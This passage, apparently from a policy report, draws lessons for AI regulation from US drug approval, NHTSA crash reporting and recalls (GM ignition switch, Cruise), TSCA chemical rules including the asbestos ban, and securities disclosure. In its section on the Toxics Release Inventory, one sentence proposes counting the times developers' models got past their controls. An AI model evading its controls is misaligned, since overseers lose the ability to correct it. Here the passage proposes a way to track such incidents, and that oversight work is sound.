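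Peltzman used sales to test whether the missing drugs would have been useless, in which case patients had lost nothing. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but after four years it had barely changed. He concluded that ineffective drugs had been a small problem. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because existing drugs faced less price competition.

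Peltzman's highest estimate of the savings on ineffective drugs was about $139 million a year, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing such drugs. He compared the amendments' net effect to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion a year that Americans spent on prescriptions, but warned readers to treat his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Critics mainly objected to using sales to measure a drug's worth. Seidman reports that at Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought it should rarely be used. A doctor who treats a few patients can't easily tell a weak drug from a natural recovery, so steady sales don't prove that a drug works. Peltzman had partly anticipated this objection by checking his results against expert opinion. He found that 16 drugs that the American Medical Association's reviewers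 doubted lost about 13 percent of their market share each year, which suggests that doctors did learn something.

The FDA argued that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman's equation does account for the early decline, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations and attributes the entire later shortfall to one law. A comparison with Britain gives his argument some support. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971. Peltzman replied that the FDA's categories of important drugs were subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

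Peltzman's paper did not count the amendments' effects on safety, which is the larger gap for AI. He covered unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs in separate work, which Seidman considers highly speculative. An estimate that leaves out rare disasters can show what an approval system costs, but not whether preventing those disasters justifies the cost.

The FDA later accepted that it had been too slow with some drugs. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. Under the 1938 act, that official would have had to justify a refusal before the deadline, but after 1962 delay was enough to block a drug. Congress also pushed the FDA toward caution. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said that Congress had held too many hearings attacking approvals to count, but that he could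 not find one about a failure to approve.

An approval system can still move fast in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of his question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits".

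## US vehicle safety: from defect reports to recalls

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, can go from collecting reports to ordering a recall without a new statute. Manufacturers send it data on possible defects, and it can investigate those defects and penalise companies that withhold information. Drug officials lacked such powers in the Elixir Sulfanilamide case and had to find a technicality to act. Even with these powers, NHTSA missed a deadly fault in General Motors cars for about a decade, despite having evidence of it in its own database.

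### Sale without approval

A carmaker, unlike a drug company, can sell a new model without government approval. NHTSA writes safety standards for parts such as brakes and lamps, and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, a system called self-certification. No official has to check the vehicle or the manufacturer's tests before sale, but NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards and require a recall if they fail.

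Certification covers only risks that have a standard. As of July 2026, NHTSA was still funding research towards the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A company can therefore put driverless software into an otherwise conventional car without NHTSA's permission, although some states require permits.

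A company needs permission if its vehicle does not meet an existing standard. Zoox's robotaxi did not comply with parts of eight standards, and in July 2026 NHTSA granted it the first commercial exemption of this kind. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA also kept the power to issue operating authorisations and expand them as the technology matures.

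### The steps from report to recall

For most vehicles, the process begins after sale:

1. Manufacturers submit regular reports, and drivers send in complaints.
2. Screeners at NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation look for patterns and propose investigations.
3. Managers decide whether to open an investigation, in which staff can demand more data from the manufacturer.
4. If officials find a safety defect, they press the manufacturer to recall the product, and they can order a recall if it refuses.
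5. The manufacturer notifies owners and provides a free remedy.
6. NHTSA can seek civil penalties from a company that reports late or falsely, or fails to carry out a recall.

To force a recall, officials must show that a defect is severe and either show that it is frequent or identify its cause, according to NHTSA lawyers quoted in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The agency can therefore act on a clear pattern of failures before anyone can explain them.

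Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, but the agency's power to order one matters. Automotive Fleet describes a tyre importer, FTS, that said it could not afford to collect and replace its allegedly defective tyres. FTS announced a plan to do so after NHTSA ordered a recall.

A vehicle recall usually means a repair, but owners can often keep driving without it, and some never get it done. In November 2026 NHTSA held a workshop on speeding up recalls and getting more owners to complete them, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

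### Firestone and the TREAD Act

On 9 August 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres. After the recall, the reports known to NHTSA rose to 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries, according to Bass and Thompson's *Firestone Tire Recall*. Most of the fatal incidents reportedly involved sport utility vehicles, mainly Ford Explorers. NHTSA eventually put the death toll at 270 or more, according to FenderBender's *Safety Advocates and Families Urge Congress to End Secrecy on Vehicle Safety*.

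NHTSA had many complaints about the tyres on file before the recall. Manufacturers knew more because customers brought claims to them, but they had no general duty to pass those claims on. Congress responded by passing the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) nine weeks after the recall, shortly before an election. The act gave NHTSA until June 2002 to write the detailed reporting rules, and manufacturers began reporting in 2003.

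Under these rules, manufacturers send NHTSA "early-warning" reports every quarter. The main contents are:

- the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers, sorted by the part of the vehicle involved;
- copies of reports on individual failures from sources other than dealers, such as the company's own employees;
- every claim or notice that blames a vehicle for a death or injury.

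Manufacturers must also send in their service bulletins and report foreign recalls of similar vehicles. NHTSA can spot a trend from the counts, but it has to ask for more information to trace them to particular vehicles. Reading the individual reports can reveal a cause.

The TREAD Act also required the regulations to specify how NHTSA would use the data, according to an NHTSA presentation on the law. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments similarly plan how they will use AI disclosures. NHTSA's experience with General Motors suggests that a written plan is not enough.

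### The General Motors ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM started recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. GM's compensation fund eventually approved 124 death claims.

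Drivers had been describing the fault to NHTSA since 2003. Before the recall, GM also submitted about 15,600 reports on individual failures and 2,000 death and injury reports for the affected models. Not all concerned the switch, and GM's labels made the relevant ones hard to find. In 2005 a GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar report from 2007 under "Electrical" and a service bulletin on the problem under "Steering".

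In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper connected the ignition switch to the air bags' failure to open in a Cobalt that had hit some trees. The trooper's report noted that the switch appeared to have been in the accessory position, and that NHTSA's public website listed five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving. GM sent NHTSA the report that year. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither connected the switch to the air bags.

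That November, an NHTSA panel considered a proposal, citing 29 crashes and four deaths, to investigate air bags that had failed to open in Cobalts and Saturn Ions. The panel declined to investigate and recorded no reason. Staff later said that panel members had blamed drivers for not wearing seat belts and thought the air bags were not supposed to open when a car left the road. NHTSA's head of enforcement still wanted more information, but the screener who was monitoring the problem left in 2008 and nobody took over.

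In 2011, an NHTSA analysis of 22 models ranked GM's Cobalt fourth for deaths and second for injuries in incidents involving air bags. The following year, GM began sending documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that the agency's text filter could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 potentially relevant reports before the recall and noticed the filter problem only later.

### Why NHTSA did not use the data

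The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general to find out what had gone wrong. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so their findings explain only the agency's part in the failure.

Manufacturers' reports to NHTSA were unreliable. They had 24 codes for classifying incidents in vehicles with more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA gave them no detailed guidance on which to use. Some wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. NHTSA could inspect their records but had never done so, and the director of its defects office said it relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

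**The agency had too few people with the right skills.** One employee did the first check of about 330 complaints a day while spending half the day on other work. He decided on each complaint within seconds and set aside about 90 percent. The staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics. They had not established what results to expect if there were no defects, so they could not tell a warning from chance variation. Three screeners who handled air bag cases had no training in air bags.

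NHTSA managers preferred to investigate cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70 percent of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 did. One division chief worried that repeated investigations without recalls would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. But the high rate suggests that NHTSA was turning away uncertain cases, which are the ones an investigation is meant to resolve. The manager in charge of the screeners expected them to find the cause of a defect before proposing an investigation, although the agency's lawyers did not think a recall always required a known cause. Three screeners did not know that their division could demand information from manufacturers at that stage.

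NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also pointed out that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had dealt with 1.6 million records in ten years, or nearly 5,800 per person each year. More staff would have helped, but two employees read the trooper's file and missed its significance. A follow-up audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan in response to an earlier review but had not carried it out.

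Outsiders can catch what officials miss, but only if they can see the data. The trooper could search drivers' complaints because NHTSA published them. Manufacturers and safety advocates have fought in court over how much of the early-warning data the public may see. California's AI incident reports are confidential, so they too will depend on a few officials noticing what matters.

### The Standing General Order on automated driving

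In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that added a faster reporting system for crashes involving automated driving. The agency needed no new law because the Safety Act already allowed it to require reports from any person by "general or special order". The order binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, including those testing prototypes.

The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. A company must report certain crashes on US public roads if either kind of system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

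NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules. The more serious category of crashes includes those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, an air bag deploys, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it also includes crashes after which a vehicle has to be towed. A company's duty to report begins when it receives notice of the crash, even from a news story it has not verified.

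NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The first amendment changed only how companies submitted reports. The latest one eased several duties:

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| More serious crashes | Report within one day, with an update on the tenth day | Report within five days, with updates only when there is new information |
| Less serious crashes of automated vehicles | Monthly report, with no minimum damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or for some cheaper crashes, such as those in which the automated vehicle hit something |
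| Months with nothing to report | Report required anyway | No report |
| Crashes involving several named companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |

One of President Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order, according to a Reuters story cited by Consumer Reports (2025). Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but complained that the amendment did little about underreporting. The order now runs until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years, according to Truck Driver News. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

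Reports under the order have led to recalls and investigations. In March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a San Francisco bus. Cruise reported the crash the next day and later recalled the software, as its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* records. That October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA's *PE23018 Open Resume* (2023) lists the evidence as two crash reports under the order and two videos posted online; the early-warning system had produced no relevant reports.

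### The Cruise case

One of those two crash reports concerned an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA the next morning. They tried to play a video of the accident, but technical difficulties kept the dragging from being shown, and they did not mention it. The written report that Cruise filed that afternoon also left it out, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise did give NHTSA the full video that day. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) (2023) wrote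 in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

| Date | Event | Size or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise files its first report with NHTSA | Omits the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report | Omits it again |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | Covers about 990 vehicles |
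| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Ends driverless operation in the state immediately |
| 3 November | Cruise files a corrected report | Describes the dragging |
| 7 November | Cruise recalls its software | Covers 950 driverless systems |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Cruise settles a federal criminal charge | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

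California acted 22 days after the accident, while the first federal penalty took almost a year. The state could move faster because Cruise needed state permits to operate, whereas NHTSA had issued no permit that it could suspend. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can suspend a permit immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and the suspension has no fixed end. Cruise could request a hearing, but the request would not lift the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems.

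The suspension also hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Two days later, the company paused its driverless fleet everywhere. It later lost its leadership and about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024), although the accident and the allegations of a cover-up also contributed. The two federal fines totaled $2 million, and both were for false reporting rather than for how the car drove.

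The recall addressed how the cars drove. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise identified the faulty software and wrote that, with an update, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise or GM owned every affected vehicle, so Cruise could update them all without persuading owners to visit a dealer. By then the driverless fleet was already off the road, so the recall mainly set a condition for its return.

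NHTSA learned much more once it investigated. Cruise identified 2,759 reports on how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business.

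### What the crash data cannot show

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report how many vehicles it operated and how far they travelled in each postal area. Cruise also had to report software updates, traffic violations and the safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report any of this, so its data cannot show which company's cars crash most often per mile.

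If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles, the second has fewer crashes but five times the crash rate. Comparing rates could still mislead, since driving on empty suburban roads is easier than driving in central San Francisco.

Companies also differ in how many crashes they detect. Some manufacturers receive detailed data from their vehicles almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. A trigger based on the number of reports would therefore penalise the companies that monitor their cars most closely. NHTSA avoids this by using reports as a reason to ask questions, and it needs no set number of them to open an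 investigation.

The published data have other weaknesses. Companies must report before they have verified the facts, several reports may describe the same crash, and a company can ask NHTSA to keep its account of the crash confidential. The order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a driverless vehicle that obstructs emergency services without hitting anything. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services, for example by blocking ambulances.

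Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the agency would use its enforcement powers if the interference continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA can adopt such standards under the 1966 act, but it is still working on them five years after it began collecting crash reports.

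## US chemicals law: enforcement powers that could rarely be used

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had the power to ban industrial chemicals since Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. By 2016 it had restricted only five of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews. The EPA often lacked evidence because the law required it to justify each test before ordering one, whereas NHTSA had evidence about GM's ignition switch and failed to use it.

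### What the 1976 act allowed

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers most chemicals except those regulated under other laws, such as drugs and pesticides. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. Existing chemicals, including asbestos, stayed on the market with no safety tests required (Rothschild 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*).

The act also required a company to disclose immediately to the EPA any information it obtained suggesting that its chemical posed a substantial risk. But companies had no general duty to look for such information, so they could avoid having to report bad test results by not running tests.

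If the EPA found that a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act let it require anything from a warning label to a total ban. Escalation was therefore built into the act and triggered by an official finding. The act did not define "unreasonable", but it required the EPA to weigh a chemical's dangers against its benefits and the economic effects of restricting it.

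Outsiders could do little to help the EPA. About 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained information that the company claimed was confidential, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency generally could not share that information with state regulators, some of whom wanted it for emergency planning. It could contest the claims but lacked the staff to contest many.

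### Needing evidence in order to demand evidence

To get from suspicion to a restriction on an existing chemical, the EPA had to go through these steps:

1. It had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that substantial amounts reached people or the environment.
2. It also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.
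3. It could then issue a rule requiring companies to run the tests.
4. If the results were bad, it had to show that the chemical actually presented an unreasonable risk, and issue another rule to restrict it.

Companies could challenge both rules in court, where the EPA had to support its findings with "substantial evidence." To order tests on a little-studied chemical made in small amounts, the agency needed some sign of danger, but without tests it might never find one. For widely used chemicals, production and exposure could justify testing without any sign of danger, although the EPA then had to gather the exposure data itself. In drug law, by contrast, the company had carried the burden of proof since 1938.

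By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. It had more success with a voluntary programme that began in 1998, in which companies started to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Industry declined to test about 300 others, and GAO doubted that the data would be sufficient to judge the risks. Even with sufficient data, the EPA would have to prove that a chemical's risk was unreasonable before restricting it.

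An AI law would have the same flaw if an agency had to show that a model might be dangerous before it could test the model. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this flaw because the European Commission can demand information without suspecting a breach.

### The asbestos ban

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case for section 6 because the danger was already well known. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers used it in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen.

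The EPA announced its plans in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. In July 1989, after further hearings, it issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future deaths as economists discount future costs. The ban would cost about $450 million to $800 million.

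Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the EPA's asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that TSCA was a suitable law for dealing with it, but they objected to how the EPA had justified a ban.

Section 6 required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared a ban with no further action, but had not calculated the costs of labels or stricter workplace controls, or how many lives they would save. The court held that the agency had to consider each option, starting with the mildest.

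In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the regulator moves up when a firm fails to cooperate. The EPA instead had to show in writing, for each product it wanted to ban, that every lower step would fail.

**Costs.** The EPA's own estimates for some products were hard to defend:

| Product | Deaths avoided by 2000 | Cost | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
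| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Across the whole rule, the cost was only about $2 million to $4 million per death avoided, without discounting, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the benefit. The EPA had stopped counting after 13 years and treated all later lives saved as an "unquantified" benefit. Because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, this excluded much of the ban's benefit. The court said the agency could not leave so many benefits uncounted and then rely on them to justify the cost.

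**Substitutes.** The EPA had refused to assess the risks of the products that would replace asbestos, although it conceded that making one of them, plastic pipe, might carry a similar cancer risk. A study it had commissioned also raised doubts about the safety of asbestos-free replacement brakes in cars designed for asbestos brakes. The judges were otherwise impressed by the case against asbestos brakes, but would not uphold a ban that might cause more fatal crashes.

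For some products, the EPA estimated exposure from data on similar activities. It told the public about this method only after the hearings had ended, so manufacturers could not challenge it. Almost 80 percent of the expected benefit for gaskets was based on those estimates.

The court left in place the bans on new uses and on products that nobody was making or importing when the EPA issued the rule, but the products that were still exposing workers stayed on sale.

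### Why the EPA stopped trying

The agency never reissued the rule or attempted another section 6 ban before the law changed in 2016. In 1994, GAO counted five existing chemicals that had been restricted, and its *Chemical Regulation* gave the same total in 2013. One was asbestos. Another was the group of industrial chemicals known as PCBs, which Congress itself had restricted in the text of TSCA.

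Many legislators, environmental groups and EPA staff blamed the statute. They argued that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not justify banning asbestos, the agency had no hope of banning any other substance. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation, arguing that no substance is completely safe and that a ban also takes away a material's benefits.

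Rothschild found a different explanation in the EPA's archives. The White House budget office had fought the agency over whether asbestos was the EPA's responsibility or the workplace safety regulator's, and the EPA had refused to put numbers on many of the health benefits. Rothschild argues that the EPA already had the information to justify the ban on cost-benefit grounds but chose not to use it.

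That is a good answer to the court's complaint about costs, but a weaker one to the "least burdensome" requirement, because the EPA would still have had to analyse the milder options product by product. For less-studied chemicals, it would also have lacked decades of research to draw on. Both the statute and the agency were at fault, because the statute made the power difficult to use and the agency treated it as unusable after one defeat.

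### The 2016 reform

The states helped break the deadlock. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and companies often reformulated a product nationwide to satisfy the strictest state. The chemical industry began to press for uniform federal rules. In 2016 Democrats accepted broader preemption of state controls in return for a stronger TSCA, and Congress passed the reform with bipartisan support.

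Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, trace the reform partly to long-standing concern that the EPA lacked sufficient authority to obtain information and regulate chemicals. The main changes were these:

| | 1976 act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests | By rule, after finding a possible risk or high production and exposure | Also by direct order, if the EPA needs data to prioritise or evaluate a chemical |
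| Reviewing existing chemicals | No general duty | Continuous reviews, with at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation by the end of 2019 |
| Deadlines | None for most reviews | About three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to issue a final rule, with limited extensions |
| Judging whether a risk is unreasonable | Costs count | Costs do not count, though the EPA must consider them when it chooses a restriction |
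| Choosing a restriction | The least burdensome that protects adequately | Whatever is necessary to remove the unreasonable risk |
| Standard in court | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

The testing change largely solved the circular problem, because a lack of data is now a reason to order tests. With the deadlines, the EPA no longer needs an alarming discovery to begin a review. But Congress kept the "substantial evidence" standard, which courts have treated as stricter than the usual test for agency rules.

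### Two rules from 2024

In 2024 the EPA issued restrictions on five existing chemicals, as many as it had restricted in the 40 years before the reform. Opponents challenged all five in court.

One of the five was chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States. In March 2024, 45 years after it first announced its plans for asbestos, the EPA issued a rule banning uses such as brakes, gaskets and the filters that some chlorine plants depend on. The deadlines vary by use.

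In June 2025, under President Trump, the EPA told the court it would reconsider whether the ban went too far, which it expected to take about 30 months (Chemical Processing, *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*, 2025). Three weeks later, it dropped the plan and said it would explore guidance for companies instead (Mondaq, *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance*, 2025).

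On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges to the EPA's asbestos rule. The trade associations that thought the rule too strict and the unions and health groups that thought it too weak had all failed to show with evidence that it injured them or their members. The rule therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had acted lawfully, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

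The EPA had already lost a more important case on 15 September 2026, when another panel of the same court struck down its rule on methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill people who breathe too much of it. The rule had banned 40 uses and set strict exposure limits for the other 13. The ruling was the first in which a federal court interpreted the reformed section 6 in any depth, according to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*.

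The judges held that the EPA must assess the risk of each use separately instead of making one finding for the whole chemical. They also said the EPA had ignored evidence that workers wore protective equipment, and had based each of its exposure limits on a single study. The EPA's limit for an eight-hour day was 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard. In the court's view, the EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable, and had banned uses without showing that a ban was necessary or seriously considering the alternatives.

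That last criticism restores part of the burden that Congress tried to remove when it deleted "least burdensome". The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, said the ruling confirmed that TSCA was "not a zero-risk statute". Toxic-Free Future, a health advocacy group, said the decision came at the expense of people exposed to a chemical whose dangers were well known. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* notes that the EPA's 2020 evaluation found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses, even though it assumed that workers wore protective equipment. Under a later administration, the agency replaced that evaluation with the one the court rejected.

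Courts have yet to decide the cases on the other three chemicals. In one of them, the EPA has asked for a pause until 31 December 2026 while it works out how the ruling affects its approach.

The court also treated "unreasonable risk" as a legal standard for judges to interpret, not a technical finding on which they should defer to the agency. A US law that let officials suspend an AI model for posing an "unreasonable" risk would be open to the same treatment. Its drafters could reduce that danger by specifying which findings justify a suspension and whether officials must try milder measures first.

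### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress took a different approach to factory pollution in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The EPA publishes each factory's figures. The inventory sets no limit on releases, and the EPA can demand a report without proving that the factory is causing harm.

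According to the EPA, manufacturers' releases of a consistent set of chemicals fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999. Publicity probably contributed. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, which gave managers a reason to care about later figures.

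But other laws were also cutting pollution in the same years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty was phasing out several listed chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Almost all large manufacturers began reporting at once, so researchers have no obvious group of similar factories to compare them with. They also have no equivalent figures from before the inventory existed.

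Some of the fall in reported releases may also not reflect a fall in pollution. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method of calculation can lower the reported figure without any change in pollution. They can also switch to a chemical that is not on the list. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that the readings did not always show similar declines.

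Unlike SB 53, the inventory still gave the public a number for each site that anyone could compare with neighbouring sites and with the previous year. An AI law could likewise give the public a yearly count of the times each developer's models got past their controls, although, as with counts of car crashes, the number would partly reflect how closely each company looked for such incidents.

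## US securities law: from disclosure to audits and certification

US securities law, which governs the sale of shares and bonds, has relied on disclosure since 1933. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, it makes companies publish information and leaves others to act on it. In 2001 and 2002, frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed that audited accounts could be badly wrong. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives certify their companies' reports and created a public overseer for auditors. The Act still did not require companies to get government approval for how they used investors' money.

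### The choice made in 1933

The states regulated securities before the federal government did. Starting with Kansas in 1911, they passed "blue sky" laws, many of which let officials block an offering they considered unfair or too risky, even if the seller had described it honestly. This practice is called merit review. In 1980 Massachusetts used it to keep its residents from buying Apple's first public shares, so they missed a very profitable investment. A regulator that judges risk for everyone will sometimes make such mistakes, though one famous example doesn't discredit merit review, since few people remember the bad offerings that officials stopped.

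Congress chose differently after the stock market crash of 1929. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt told it that the federal government should do nothing that might look like approving or guaranteeing a security. He wanted to add "let the seller also beware" to "buyer beware". Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may sell shares in a venture that will probably fail if it discloses the facts that matter. It may not tell buyers that federal officials have approved the shares, which rules out claims like the one Johnson printed on his cancer remedies.

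The act also preserved the states' power to regulate securities, as the law review article *Gotterdammerung for Securities Act* points out. Congress did not bar the states from reviewing the merits of shares listed on the main national exchanges until 1996, so federal disclosure and stricter state rules coexisted for 63 years. With AI, Congress has considered displacing state laws before passing any federal disclosure law.

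### How the law makes disclosures reliable

Before offering shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and risks. Under the 1933 act, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless officials intervene. Congress adopted a similar 60-day rule for new drugs in 1938. Drug officials had to judge whether the product was safe, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) judge only whether the company has told buyers enough. In practice, companies usually delay the sale until the staff have no more questions.

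If a statement contains a material falsehood or omission, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor, the SEC can issue a stop order after notice and a hearing. Sales under that statement must then stop. Once the company corrects the statement as the order requires, the SEC must lift the order.

The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing, for example while it checks doubtful claims about the company. It once suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Legislators who want emergency orders against AI models to expire would need a similar limit on renewals.

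Private lawsuits give companies a further reason to be accurate. Buyers who lose money can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement without proving the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the banks that sell the shares and the accountants who certify the figures are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care, so they have a reason to check what the company says.

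The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also created the SEC, extended these duties beyond the first sale. Companies listed on an exchange had to file regular reports, including annual accounts audited by an independent accountant. Officers who misrepresented material facts became liable to investors who had relied on them, and the burden of proof fell on the company, according to Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*. Binz and Graham also cite a count showing that in the first four years, the SEC won injunctions against 657 firms and individuals, and the Justice Department won 403 criminal convictions.

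Companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. The SEC has proposed letting them report twice a year instead, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026).

### Enron, WorldCom and the auditor who depends on the client

A company chooses and pays the firm that audits it, so an auditor who objects to the accounts risks losing the client. By 2000 the large audit firms also sold consulting services to the companies they audited. That year Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and a partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both.

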